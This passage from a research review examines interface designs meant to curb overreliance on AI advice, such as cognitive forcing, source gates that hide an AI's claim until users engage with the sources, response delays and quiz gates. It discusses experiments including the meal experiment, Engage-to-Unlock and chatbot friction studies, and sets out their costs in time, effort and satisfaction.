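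Across all meals, the forcing designs did no better than plain explanations, perhaps partly because people also rejected more good advice. Based on the averages in the table, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with plain explanations and 67% with forcing. On these figures, d′ rises from about 0.2 with plain explanations to 0.5 with forcing, so forcing seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad, not just made them more suspicious. This estimate is rough, partly because d′ suits a choice between accepting and rejecting better than a choice among ten ingredients.

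The balance between these effects depends on how often the AI is wrong. Forcing gains about 19 points when it is wrong and loses about 5 when it is right. If e is the share of wrong suggestions, the two cancel out when

19 × e = 5 × (1 − e)

which gives an e of about 21%. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time and people behaved in the same way, they would find the right ingredient 69% of the time with plain explanations and 65% with forcing. The 5-point loss could be due to chance. If it is real, though, forcing people to stop at every suggestion from an accurate AI would lead to more mistakes overall, and would make sense only where accepting bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

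The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. Each had fewer than 50 users on average, so the experiment was too small to show whether making people decide first works better than making them wait.

### How people rated the designs, and who gained

In their abstract, Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The average ratings only partly support this. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than plain explanations (2.95 for forcing designs, 2.64 for plain explanations). But their trust in the AI (3.72 and 3.91) and their wish to use the system frequently (3.62 and 3.78) did not differ significantly. They found the task about equally difficult with both kinds of design (2.84 and 2.86), and harder with no AI (3.66).

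The evidence for a trade-off comes from correlations. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted and liked the system more did worse, while people who found the task difficult were better at finding the right ingredient. A design that annoys people by making them think harder could produce this pattern. But the pattern could also arise among people using the same design, because someone who notices the AI's mistake has good reason to trust it less.

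Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants into two halves by their need for cognition, or enjoyment of effortful thinking.

| | Higher need for cognition: plain | Higher: forcing | Lower need for cognition: plain | Lower: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Chose the best ingredient and replacement when the AI was wrong | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
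| Agreed with the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Wish to use the system frequently (1–5) | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |

Participants in the halves with higher and lower need for cognition both became significantly better at finding the right ingredient. Only the higher half, which already did better on the full task, improved significantly on it. Buçinca and colleagues therefore warn that cognitive forcing may widen the gap between the two halves. The evidence for this is fairly weak because they tested each half separately, and a significant gain in only one half does not show that the gains differ.

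People with a higher need for cognition agreed with the AI's wrong choice more often than people with a lower need, but this doesn't mean the second group was better at catching errors. With plain explanations, both groups found the right ingredient about equally rarely, but people with a lower need for cognition more often chose some other wrong ingredient (38% compared with 16%).

People with a higher need for cognition gained most from the forcing designs, but trusted and preferred them significantly less than plain explanations. Other participants' ratings did not differ significantly between the two. This is somewhat surprising, because people who enjoy thinking might be expected to mind the extra work less. Perhaps they felt they were already thinking hard enough and found the interruption patronising, but the experiment did not test this.

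### Asking people about an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested steps that told people what to think about, which the steps in the meal experiment did not. They describe the meal experiment as having required people to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but it did not. Their own 214 participants, in Britain and the United States, reviewed AI output for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a city council meeting. For each task, GPT-4o had written a plan of four to six steps and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which the draft repeated.

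Participants read the plan and draft, rated how ready they were to use and then completed one of four steps:

- **Assumptions:** they chose a step in the plan and identified an assumption that the AI might have made, either from a list or in their own words.
- **What if:** they chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both:** they answered the question about assumptions and then the "what if" question.
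- **Control:** they only clicked a "Proceed" button.

They then rated the output again and wrote feedback, which the researchers used to judge whether they had found the errors.

Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the "what if" group, a significant difference (p = 0.008), but none of the three forcing groups differed significantly from the control group. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that the assumptions question works better than the "what if" question, but not that either works better than no question. GPT-4o wrote the listed assumptions, while the "what if" questions came from a template. The assumptions group thus received extra information about the plan, which may have helped them more than reflection did.

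A second analysis in the appendix, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the main result. It gives an accuracy of 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for the group that answered both questions, 52% for the control group and 58% for the "what if" group, which reverses the order in the raw data. It also shows people doing better on the tasks with errors, whereas they did worse in the raw data. Both reversals would make sense if the model had predicted mistakes instead of correct judgements. The appendix is inconsistent on this point, describing the assumptions group in one place as less likely to judge incorrectly and in another as the least accurate. The comparison with the control group is also unclear, because one test gives p = 0.002 and another, which corrects for multiple comparisons, gives p = 0.33.

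Participants rated both questions together as significantly more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance and took more mental effort than the question about assumptions. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried each question and the control, six preferred the question about assumptions, four preferred the "what if" question, and one preferred neither, saying the "what if" question "interrupted my thought process".

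### Partial explanations and what people feel able to judge

Sander de Jong and colleagues tested partial explanations in two experiments published in 2025. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Ghosh and colleagues cite this work as an example of a design that reduced overreliance by withholding part of the AI's reasoning.

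De Jong (2026) adds, in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, that need for cognition mattered in much the same way as in the meal experiment. De Jong also writes that people engaged with the partial explanations when they felt able to work out the answer themselves, but otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion.

The second point suggests that forcing functions, like accuracy prompts, are limited by what people already know. Almost anyone can look for rice in a photo, and people without AI found the right ingredient in about half of the meals where the AI failed. Far fewer people can judge a claim about an investment fund or a drug without looking it up. As AI improves, its remaining errors are likely to be in areas where users know least, and there people may accept the AI's answer even after a forced pause.

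People can also feel able to judge when they aren't. If they had to answer first in an experiment like Kim and colleagues', where the wrong answer often sounded more likely, many would commit themselves to it. They might then stick to it even when a chatbot correctly disagreed, so a design meant to reduce overreliance could increase underreliance.

### Waiting for a chatbot

Waiting is the simplest form of forcing to add to a chatbot, but people may not use the time to think. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 Americans complete three tasks with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Some created something, such as a slogan, and others gave advice, such as to a friend considering a career change. Depending on their group, they waited about 2, 9 or 20 seconds after each message for the chatbot to begin its reply.

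The delay had no significant effect on how many prompts people wrote, how often they copied the chatbot's text or how much effort they reported. But on a seven-point scale, people rated the replies more thoughtful after waits of 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11) than after 2 seconds (5.76). They also found the replies more useful after 9 seconds (6.44) than after 2 (6.19). The same model wrote all the replies, so these differences came from the wait rather than from better answers.

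Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only five described using the time productively, for example to plan their next question or reread the instructions, and all five were in the 9-second groups. A few said they had adapted by putting more into each prompt or double-checking the output, mostly after longer waits.

A delay could therefore increase overreliance by making people think the AI has worked harder on its answer. Tan and colleagues could not test this because they did not plant any errors or measure overreliance. The delay did not significantly change how much people trusted the chatbot's information. The meal experiment had a longer wait of 30 seconds, during which people could study the photo and the two lists. In a chat, people often have nothing new to look at while they wait. A delay may work better if the interface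 gives them something specific to do, though that makes it more like a decide-first design.

### Access early or late

Deciding first can also mean working without the AI for much longer than a guess takes. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 Americans to imagine sitting on the council of a city with contaminated water. The company responsible had offered to address the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits and gave up any future claims. Participants read up to seven documents, including a leaked estimate of the cleanup costs and a campaign group's pamphlet, and wrote an essay on whether to accept the offer.

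Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. A chatbot with access to the documents was available for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and comments on how trustworthy a document was, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors. A language model scored the essays, and one of the researchers checked 100 of them by hand.

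| | Early access | Access throughout | Late access | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Documents recalled (of 7), 30 minutes | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |

Among people given 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot early scored about twice as high as those who got it late. Those who had it throughout also scored significantly higher than the late group, but no group differed significantly from people without a chatbot. In the late group, 38% made little or no use of it. Some had probably run out of time to use its answers.

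With 30 minutes, the order reversed, and people who started without the chatbot scored about a point higher. Zhi and colleagues write in their abstract that access from the start "impaired" performance when people had enough time, but none of the differences in essay scores between the 30-minute groups was significant. The evidence is stronger that the effect of timing depends on how much time people have (p < 0.001). An extra 20 minutes added 3.9 points for people with late access and 3.0 for those without a chatbot, but only 1.2 for those with access throughout and 0.7 for those with early access.

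The chatbot seems to have replaced some of the reading. In the 30-minute groups, people who had the chatbot throughout looked at an average of 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for people without one. They also remembered significantly fewer documents and were worse at judging which ones were trustworthy (34% correct versus 44%). People barely noticed such differences, as their ratings of their own critical thinking hardly depended on when they had the chatbot.

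Late access did have one clear advantage over no chatbot. With 30 minutes, both groups made about the same number of valid arguments, but the late-access group's were less one-sided. The average gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer was 3.4 with late access and 4.4 without a chatbot. Eight people who had argued only against the offer before getting access then added an average of about two arguments in favour that the chatbot had also mentioned. The chatbot thus drew their attention to points they had overlooked.

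These results support letting people work alone before they get AI help, unless they are short of time. But the results concern the quality of an argument, not the acceptance of false claims. The researchers' own tests found no case where the chatbot misrepresented a document, so participants had few if any errors to catch. Late access also gave people 20 minutes with the documents, so any benefit may have come from reading them rather than from the delay itself.

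### Repeated use

Forcing functions may become less effective as people get used to them. De Jong points out that researchers have mostly tested these designs in single sessions, and that people may learn to respond to a reflection prompt without thinking, just as they learn to dismiss warnings. Someone who has to enter a guess fifty times a day could type the first thing that comes to mind. Even if the prompts keep working, people may come to depend on them. De Jong asks whether professionals who reflect only when a system prompts them will still question an answer without a prompt.

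Buçinca and colleagues suggest using strong forcing functions only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. The system would predict which cases those are from the AI's uncertainty and the user's need for cognition. If the predictions were good, this would reduce the tedium and the loss of good advice. But when the AI is confident and wrong, as in many hallucinations, the system would not interrupt the user, even though these are the cases where an interruption is most needed.

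A novice may learn more by working without the AI's suggestion, while an expert who can judge it at once may find the wait tedious. Treating them differently requires the system to assess how competent each of them is. De Jong notes that this takes away some of professionals' control over their own development, and that experienced people may take a forced pause as a sign of doubt about their ability.

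## Making users engage with the sources before the answer appears

A source gate withholds an AI-generated claim until the user has done something with the sources behind it, such as selecting a passage or answering a question about them. It combines a forced pause with evidence because a pause alone does little for people who lack the knowledge to judge the claim.

Requiring users to engage with the sources before the answer appears is stricter than just showing the sources first, where users can press "Next" without reading anything. It also differs from the decide-first design in the meal experiment, where people chose without consulting any source. In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking task, by contrast, the AI's verdict came first and the evidence was optional.

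### From the query to the revealed claim

A source gate works as follows:

1. The system searches for sources that bear on the user's question.
2. It shows the sources, or the relevant passages, and hides the AI's claim.
3. It tests whether the user has engaged with them. A user who fails goes back to the sources.
4. It reveals the claim.
5. The user compares the claim with the sources and can revise any view they have formed.

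The system has to search for sources before it writes the answer. If it wrote the answer first and found citations afterwards, as Agnoli and colleagues suspect Google's AI may do, users who had to read the sources first would be studying evidence that the system had picked to fit its claim.

The chatbot wrongly answered "BlackRock" to the question about a $5 billion fund for India. With a source gate, a user who typed that question would see, for example, three passages instead of an answer. One describes a technology company's plan to build data centres in India, one describes BlackRock's existing business there, and one reports an investment firm's new fund for Asia as a whole. Below them is a task: "Select a sentence that reports a $5 billion fund for India, or choose 'None of these'."

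After the user reads the passages and chooses "None of these", the chatbot's answer appears and names BlackRock. The user goes back to the passage about BlackRock, sees that it mentions no fund, and either rejects the answer or searches further.

Small changes to the task could defeat its purpose. Asking which passage supports the claim about BlackRock would reveal the claim before the user had read anything. Without the "None of these" option, a user who found no fitting passage would have to pick one anyway, and might later remember it as support.

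How the system marks the response also matters. If it compares the response with its own answer, it will treat "None of these" as a mistake and send the user back until they pick the passage about BlackRock, pushing them towards the error. If it accepts any response, "None of these" becomes the quickest way through for someone who has read nothing. A designer could have a separate model mark the response using the passages but not the claim, although that model could also be wrong.

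Requiring users to select the supporting sentence in a source before they see the AI's answer is less useful for simple facts when the AI is right, because that sentence already contains the answer and revealing the claim only confirms it. The requirement makes more sense for answers that combine several sources, because the AI then adds something the user has not already found. But engagement with such answers is harder to test, since a question about one passage covers only part of the evidence.

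### What each test of engagement proves

No test can directly measure whether someone has understood a source. Each test records an action that people who understand the source are more likely to take, but people who don't understand it can often do the same.

| Test | What a pass proves | How a user can fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a link | The page opened | Close it at once |
| Scrolling to the end | The text moved across the screen | Drag the scroll bar |
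| Spending a minimum time | The page stayed open | Look at something else |
| Selecting a supporting passage | The user found text that seems to fit | Search for a keyword and pick that sentence |
| Answering a question | The user knew, found or guessed a detail | Guess, try again or ask another chatbot |
| Writing a provisional view | The user entered text on the subject | Pad it, paste it or write from general knowledge |

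A simple formula shows how much a pass reveals. Suppose that a share r of users read the source properly, that they pass the test with probability a, and that everyone else passes with probability b. The share of passes that come from people who read the source is

r × a / (r × a + (1 − r) × b)

Suppose 40% of users read the source. If they only have to open a link, which everyone can do, 40% of those who pass will have read it, the same share as with no test. If they have to answer a question that 90% of readers and 30% of non-readers get right, the share rises to 67%. A harder question that 60% of readers and 10% of non-readers get right would raise it to 80%, but would also shut out 16 of every 100 users even though they had read the source, compared with four for the easier question.

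The best measurements of such tests come from research on privacy policies. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents to read the policy of a children's learning app and decide whether to accept it. The parents had to scroll to the end before they could continue. They then answered six questions about the policy and needed at least five correct answers to pass.

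Scrolling through the policy was almost no evidence that parents understood it. Those who saw it as plain text spent a median of 10 seconds on it, and only 17.4% passed. Another group saw the policy in six sections with the key statements highlighted, and had to stay on each section for at least five seconds. They spent a median of 55 seconds, and 30.6% passed. But in a group with the same sections and minimum times, plus short explanations of the highlighted terms, only 14.5% passed at the first attempt. Neither result differed significantly from the plain-text result, so enforced time did not clearly improve understanding. An "I have read this" checkbox would probably be no better, since about 85% of participants agreed that they understood the policy.

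In three of the six groups, people had to pass the quiz before they could accept the policy. Those who failed saw which questions they had got wrong, reviewed the material and had one more try. Two thirds of those who retook the quiz improved their score, but they knew which answers to look for, so some may have learned the answers to the quiz rather than the policy. Even in the group that improved most, people changed about a fifth of their correct answers to wrong ones, which suggests that some of the correct answers had been guesses.

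Of the 151 people in these groups, 38 passed on the first attempt and 29 on the second. The other 84, or 56%, never passed. If users had needed to pass to see an AI's answer, more than half would not have seen it. A designer could make the questions easier, but then more people would pass without understanding the policy.

Ma and colleagues' experiment also raises a more basic doubt about gates. In the groups where anyone could accept the policy, 96.9% of those who passed the quiz accepted it, as did 97.3% of those who failed, so understanding the policy made no visible difference to the decision. The parents who understood it may have found it acceptable, but the result shows that a comprehension test does not measure judgement. Someone could answer a question about a source correctly and then accept a claim that the source contradicts.

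Written responses seem harder to fake, but some people still fake them. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people try six chatbots with built-in obstacles. One chatbot required prompts of at least 20 words. Chen and Gero had already found that people could easily get around a minimum length, so the chatbot also rejected prompts that repeated the same sentence more than three times. Even so, one participant reached the minimum with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in text the chatbot had written earlier.

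Another of the chatbots asked people to write their own tentative answer before it replied, much like the provisional view in a source gate. Participants often wrote a real position rather than the minimum. One wrote what they knew about space exploration, then asked the chatbot to combine it with further ideas. But only this one of the six designs did not improve people's memory of what they had written, compared with an ordinary chatbot. With 24 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

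*Prober.ai* (Bi, Wei and Zhou, 2026) describes a stricter test in a prototype for students. The AI asks questions about weaknesses in a student's essay and withholds its suggestions until the student has written a defence. In an earlier version, a single character was enough. The new version requires at least 18 words, a word such as "because" or "therefore", and some overlap with the words in the question and the relevant part of the essay. It also rejects fillers such as "idk". If the defence passes, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 checks whether it addresses the right point.

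A student could satisfy the word checks by repeating the question's terms around "because", so the model's judgement matters most. But the model could also reject a good defence. Bi and colleagues let students who keep failing unlock a hint after two rounds of coaching if they make a genuine attempt of at least 10 words. A source gate would need a similar exception, though it would also let through people who deliberately failed twice.

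Asking users to select a relevant passage is probably the best way to make them engage with the sources before the answer appears, provided that they can choose "None of these" and must give a short reason for their choice. Doing this honestly requires them to connect the source with the question, whereas a quiz can test a detail irrelevant to the claim.

### Articles before sharing, quizzes before commenting

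News and social media sites tried similar ideas before AI answers became common. In June 2020, Twitter (now X) began showing a message to people about to share an article they had not opened. According to Fortune (2020), it applied only to Android phones at first, and the company said that "you may want to read it before you Tweet it". The message was only a prompt, so people could still share the article unread.

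Twitter announced the results in September 2020, in a post that appears in TechRadar's *Twitter prompt for making people read articles before re-tweeting is effective*. People opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and the number who opened an article before sharing it rose by 33%. Some people decided not to share an article after opening it. The Star's *Twitter to prompt users to read an article before they retweet it* (2020) reports the first figure as 40% more people opening articles, but the same people could have opened more articles.

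These are relative increases, so they do not show how many articles people still shared unread. If people had opened 30 of every 100 articles before sharing them, a 33% rise would bring this to about 40, leaving about 60 shared unopened. Twitter could also see only whether someone had opened the link in its app, so someone who had read the article elsewhere would get the prompt, while someone who had opened it for a second would not. The figures suggest that a prompt can get more people to open a source, but not that they read it or shared fewer false claims.

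In February 2017, NRKbeta, the technology site of Norway's public broadcaster, began requiring readers of some stories to answer three multiple-choice questions before they could comment. For a story about a proposed surveillance law, one question asked what the abbreviation "DGF" stood for. The editors hoped that people who had read the story would have a more useful discussion. In Nieman Lab's *This site is "taking the edge off rant mode"* (2017), the editor Marius Arnesen adds that even 15 seconds spent on the quiz might calm someone down.

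By January 2018, the site had used the quiz on 30 stories. According to CJR's *A news site gave would-be commenters a quiz. Here's what happened* (2018), readers had passed it about 5,500 times, failed it about 11,000 times and posted about 1,200 comments. Many of the failures were unrelated to whether people had read the story. About 1,600 came from one quiz that nobody could pass because a journalist had forgotten to mark the correct answer. Without those, the failure rate falls from about 67% to 63%. News coverage also brought foreign visitors who could not read the Norwegian questions. For one story in English, readers could find an answer only by zooming in on a picture.

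Readers passed the quiz more than four times for every comment they posted. Ståle Grut, the journalist who had the idea, thought many treated it as a game to test their memory. Nieman Lab's *Remember that Norwegian site that made readers take a quiz before commenting?* (2017) also reports his view that the quiz favoured "the most eager with the most time on their hands". The appeal of a game could be useful for a source gate, because people who enjoy a quiz may look at a source they would otherwise skip.

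The quiz's effect on the discussions is less clear. In November 2017, commenters on an essay about the iPhone X were arguing about whether the writer should have capitalised the "i" in "iPhone". The site added a quiz after a few hours, and the argument stopped abruptly. But this is a single case, and the discussion might have moved on anyway. The editors also chose which stories got a quiz and had no comparison group. Some odd comments still got through. Of the 15 people who commented on an article by Grut about the quiz itself, two posted random excerpts from the article and one wrote, in Norwegian, "My hovercraft is full of eels!" Another problem was that one reader published a script for getting around the quiz.

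If the quiz did improve discussions, Arnesen's remark about 15 seconds suggests two possible reasons. Commenters may have understood the story better, or the delay may have given them time to cool off. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a group that waited just as long without having to pass the quiz.

### Unlocking a chatbot by writing first

In October 2026, Su, Rimell and colleagues published *Who Thinks First?*, an experiment with such a group. They asked 398 people, nearly all with a university degree, to write at least 200 words about the four-day working week. All participants could read the same summaries of four sources, two with evidence in favour and two with evidence against.

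In Su and colleagues' Engage-to-Unlock design, people could talk to a chatbot from the start, but at first only in a guidance mode that helped them develop their own ideas without writing the essay for them. The chatbot would generate text only after the essay contained a position, such as support for a four-day week, and at least one claim supporting it. A language model assessed the draft as the person wrote, and a circular indicator showed their progress. A complete position and a complete claim each filled half the circle, and a partial version of either filled a quarter. Su and colleagues tested the model on 30 essays that people had already labelled. It identified the parts of an argument fairly accurately, with an F1 score of 91.5%, which accounts for both missed parts and false alarms.

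The experiment had four groups:

- **Engage-to-Unlock:** 107 people had to meet the writing requirement before the chatbot would generate text.
- **Matched unlock:** 94 people had the same guidance mode, but text generation became available after a set time. If someone in the Engage-to-Unlock group had unlocked it after nine minutes, a person in this group would also get it after nine minutes, whatever they had written.
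- **Standard chatbot:** 98 people could have the chatbot generate text from the start.
- **No AI:** 99 people wrote without a chatbot.

Afterwards, everyone worked without AI help to judge eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Four were sound, and the other four either misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it did not justify. Participants could consult the source summaries, and had to decide whether each passage was flawed and, if so, what kind of error it contained.

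The table shows the main results for the three groups with a chatbot. The detection rates are calculated from the other two percentages for flawed passages.

| | Engage-to-Unlock | Matched unlock | Standard chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to the chatbot | 7.7 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Share of essay copied from the chatbot | 27% | 25% | 47% |
| Time spent writing | 28.0 min | 27.6 min | 23.3 min |
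| Time spent judging passages | 17.4 min | 20.3 min | 22.2 min |
| Flawed passages detected | 49% | 53% | 49% |
| Detected errors classified correctly | 90% | 84% | 78% |
| Flawed passages detected and classified correctly | 44% | 45% | 38% |

There is no evidence that Engage-to-Unlock improved discernment or made people better at spotting errors. Overall accuracy on the eight passages ranged from 62% to 66% across the four groups, with no significant differences. The standard chatbot group and the Engage-to-Unlock group each detected about half of the flawed passages.

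Engage-to-Unlock users were better at explaining the errors they had noticed, correctly classifying 90% of them, compared with 78% for users of the standard chatbot (p = 0.003). But the groups detected different errors, and one group's may have been easier to classify. Engage-to-Unlock users detected and correctly classified 44% of all the flawed passages, compared with 38% for standard chatbot users, but this difference was not significant. The matched group did just as well, at 45%.

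Engage-to-Unlock users also judged the passages in 17.4 minutes, significantly faster than the standard chatbot group (22.2 minutes) and the matched group (20.3 minutes). Su and colleagues suggest that people who think about a task before getting generated text understand the task better, and so need less time to judge AI output later. The group without AI does not fit this explanation well, because they had to do all the thinking themselves yet took 21.0 minutes and detected only about 45% of the flawed passages.

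The guidance mode may have helped. Engage-to-Unlock users sent more than twice as many messages as people with the standard chatbot, and 81% of the Engage-to-Unlock messages were in guidance mode. The standard chatbot had no such mode, so comparing the two groups cannot separate the effect of the gate from that of the guidance. Many people also seem not to have wanted the text generation that the gate withheld. Of the 107 people in the Engage-to-Unlock group, 98 unlocked it, but only 46 of them used it.

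Another possibility is that participants had a rough limit on how long they would spend on the whole study, which paid a fixed $30. Compared with standard chatbot users, Engage-to-Unlock users spent 4.8 minutes longer on the essay and 4.8 minutes less on the passages, so their total times were almost identical (45.4 and 45.5 minutes). However, the matched group also spent longer on the essay but did not speed up as much afterwards, so a self-imposed time limit cannot easily explain the whole difference.

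The gate made writing more demanding. On a seven-point scale, Engage-to-Unlock users rated the effort required at 5.15, while standard chatbot users rated it at 4.47 (p < 0.001). The matched group's ratings did not differ significantly from the Engage-to-Unlock group's. Yet people found the three chatbots about equally disruptive (3.17 for Engage-to-Unlock, 3.12 for the matched group and 3.09 for the standard chatbot), and the gate did not significantly increase frustration. One reason may be that people always had a chatbot to talk to. A gate that left them with only the sources might annoy them more.

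The matched group was an imperfect control for whether the gate did more than make people wait. Su and colleagues recruited it later instead of randomly assigning people to all four groups, so its members may have differed from the others. Also, 34 of the 94 never got text generation. Twelve finished their essays before the scheduled time, and eight had the schedule of someone who had never unlocked it. For the other 14, a fault stopped the timer after 20 minutes. The fault affected only people with long waits, so Su and colleagues kept them in the analysis to avoid removing such people selectively.

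The group is still good evidence that waiting does not guarantee engagement. Of the 60 people who did get text generation, only 22 had written a position and a supporting claim by then, and 16 had written nothing.

A more important limit for a source gate is that Engage-to-Unlock checked what participants wrote, not whether they had read the sources. The source summaries were on the screen from the start, and nobody had to open one. A participant could have unlocked text generation with "I support a four-day week because people would be less tired", which requires no evidence. The gate also withheld help with an essay rather than a factual claim, and the passages that people later judged were not behind any gate.

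### The missing test of a source gate

No published experiment appears to have required people to engage with a source before they could see an AI's claim, and then measured how many true and false claims they accepted. In the closest studies, people see the sources first but are not tested on whether they have read them.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 Americans to rate four products, such as a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product from its description, then again after seeing either customer reviews or an AI summary of reviews. They then saw whichever they had not yet seen. The researchers had reversed the meaning of some summaries, changing a camera's "fast" autofocus to "slow", for example, so the summary and the reviews could conflict.

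AI summaries had less influence on people who had already seen the reviews, which supports the idea behind a source gate. Reviews had about as much influence in either position, and could change an opinion already formed from the summary. But the experiment measured opinions and intentions to buy, which have no right answer. Reducing a summary's influence is an improvement only if the summary is wrong. If it is accurate, and the few reviews someone has read are unusual, giving it less weight would be underreliance.

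In the essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues, people with late access got the chatbot after a set time, whether or not they had read anything. Those with 30 minutes in total described how they had used it, and about 31% had turned to it for confidence or reassurance. This suggests a problem for the final step of a source gate, in which users compare the claim with the sources, because people seeking reassurance may look for agreement rather than differences. However, 15 of the 48 did make their essays less one-sided once they had access.

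A direct test would need at least four versions of the same AI answers. The first would show the claim before the sources. The second would show the sources first, without a test, and the third would use the full gate, including the test. The fourth would show the sources for as long as people spend at the gate, but wouldn't require them to do anything. Some false claims should have sources that expose the error and others should have sources that repeat it, because a gate might help with the first kind and do harm with the second.

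The experiment would have to be fairly large. In Kim and colleagues' study, people accepted 68% of wrong answers that came with sources. If each person judged one wrong answer, researchers would need about 360 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 58%. They could use fewer people if each person judged several wrong answers. They would also need to include enough correct answers to see whether people rejected more of those.

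The analysis should also include people who give up or fail at the gate. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, more than half of the people who faced a gate never got through. If researchers counted only those who passed, they would compare the most careful users of one design with all the users of another, and a gate that had no effect on judgement would still appear to improve it.

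## The cost in time, effort and satisfaction

Designs that make people stop and check take extra time and effort even when the AI is right, and many people dislike them. Delay, effort and dislike are separate problems, although reports of these designs often treat them as one. For example, a design can slow people down without annoying them, and people can dislike a tool they find useful.

### What researchers measure

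| Cost | Usual measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes on the task, from logs | Whether people spent the time thinking |
| Mental workload | Ratings straight after the task | Whether the effort was useful |
| Frustration | One item in a workload questionnaire | What annoyed people |
| Liking | Ratings, or a choice between versions | Whether people benefited |
| Perceived usefulness | Agreement that the tool helps | Whether it did help |
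| Willingness to keep using it | Stated intentions, or return visits and opt-outs | Why people stay or leave |

The standard questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, its physical demand, the time pressure, how well they did, how much effort it took and how frustrated they felt. In the original version, they also compare the six items in pairs and choose which contributed more to the workload, and the items they choose more often count for more in the overall score. Many researchers skip the comparisons and average the six ratings.

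An average workload score can hide the difference between frustration, which is undesirable, and mental demand, which a designer may want in a tool meant to make people think. *The Keyhole Effect* (2026) describes a useful distinction from cognitive load theory between load from the task itself, from a poor interface and from learning. Good design reduces the load from the interface so that people can use their effort for the other two. But a rating of a task's mental demand combines all three in one number.

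Designs that take more time or effort are not always less satisfying to use. Engage-to-Unlock took more effort than a standard chatbot but did not seem more disruptive. People in the meal experiment found the forcing designs more complex but wanted to use them about as often. Tan and colleagues found that a short wait can make a chatbot's replies seem more useful.

### Six obstacles in a chatbot

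Chen and Gero measured several of these costs for six chatbots with built-in obstacles. Their 24 participants each wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on subjects such as nuclear power and universal basic income. They wrote one with an ordinary chatbot, one without AI and one with each of these designs:

- **Think Multiplier:** the prompt had to contain at least 20 words, and the reply was at most about half as long as the prompt.
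- **User Echo:** people wrote a tentative answer of their own, and the chatbot commented on it and added ideas.
- **Hold Reveal:** the reply stayed blurred unless people held down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys together, which took both hands.
- **Timer Lockout:** people moved a slider to see the reply for 15 seconds, and could not copy it.
- **Less is More:** the chatbot wrote only one sentence at a time.
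- **Elenchus:** the chatbot only asked questions, in the style of Socrates.

After each paragraph, participants answered five of the six NASA-TLX questions, all except the one on time pressure. After an interview and 50 simple sums, they tried to write out all eight paragraphs from memory. The researchers scored their recall from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

The table shows the average recall score for each design. The other figures are increases over the ordinary chatbot. People using that chatbot took 3.15 minutes and scored 0.38 for recall.

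| | Extra minutes | Overall workload | Mental demand | Physical demand | Frustration | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | 3.4 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 7.6 | 0.61 |
| Timer Lockout | 2.0–2.3 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 7.5 | 0.67 |
| Elenchus | 3.0 | 5.6 | 8.0 | 2.9 | 6.5 | 0.78 |
| Less is More | 2.0–2.3 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 0.59 |
| Hold Reveal | 2.0–2.3 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 0.61 |
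| User Echo | 2.0–2.3 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 0.45 |
| Writing without AI | 1.3 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.88 |

(The physical demand of Elenchus is calculated from its overall workload, because the published figure is a misprint.)

All six designs significantly increased workload and time compared with the ordinary chatbot. Think Multiplier more than doubled the time, to about 6.6 minutes. On average, people also took longer with every design than the 4.5 minutes they needed without AI, and their workload was higher than when writing alone with all but User Echo. Chen and Gero tested each design only against the ordinary chatbot, so some of the smaller differences from writing alone may be due to chance. A chatbot that takes longer than writing alone needs to offer something else, such as better writing, but the study did not score the paragraphs' quality, and people did not rate their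 own performance significantly differently.

All the designs except User Echo significantly improved recall, and all six made people feel more strongly that the writing was their own. Writing without AI did best on both measures. People may have remembered more because they had written more of the words themselves, rather than because they had thought harder about the subject. The experiment also did not test whether people would catch false claims. Its topics required no factual knowledge, and the researchers did not plant errors or ask people to judge whether the chatbot was right.

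### Effort on the task and effort on the interface

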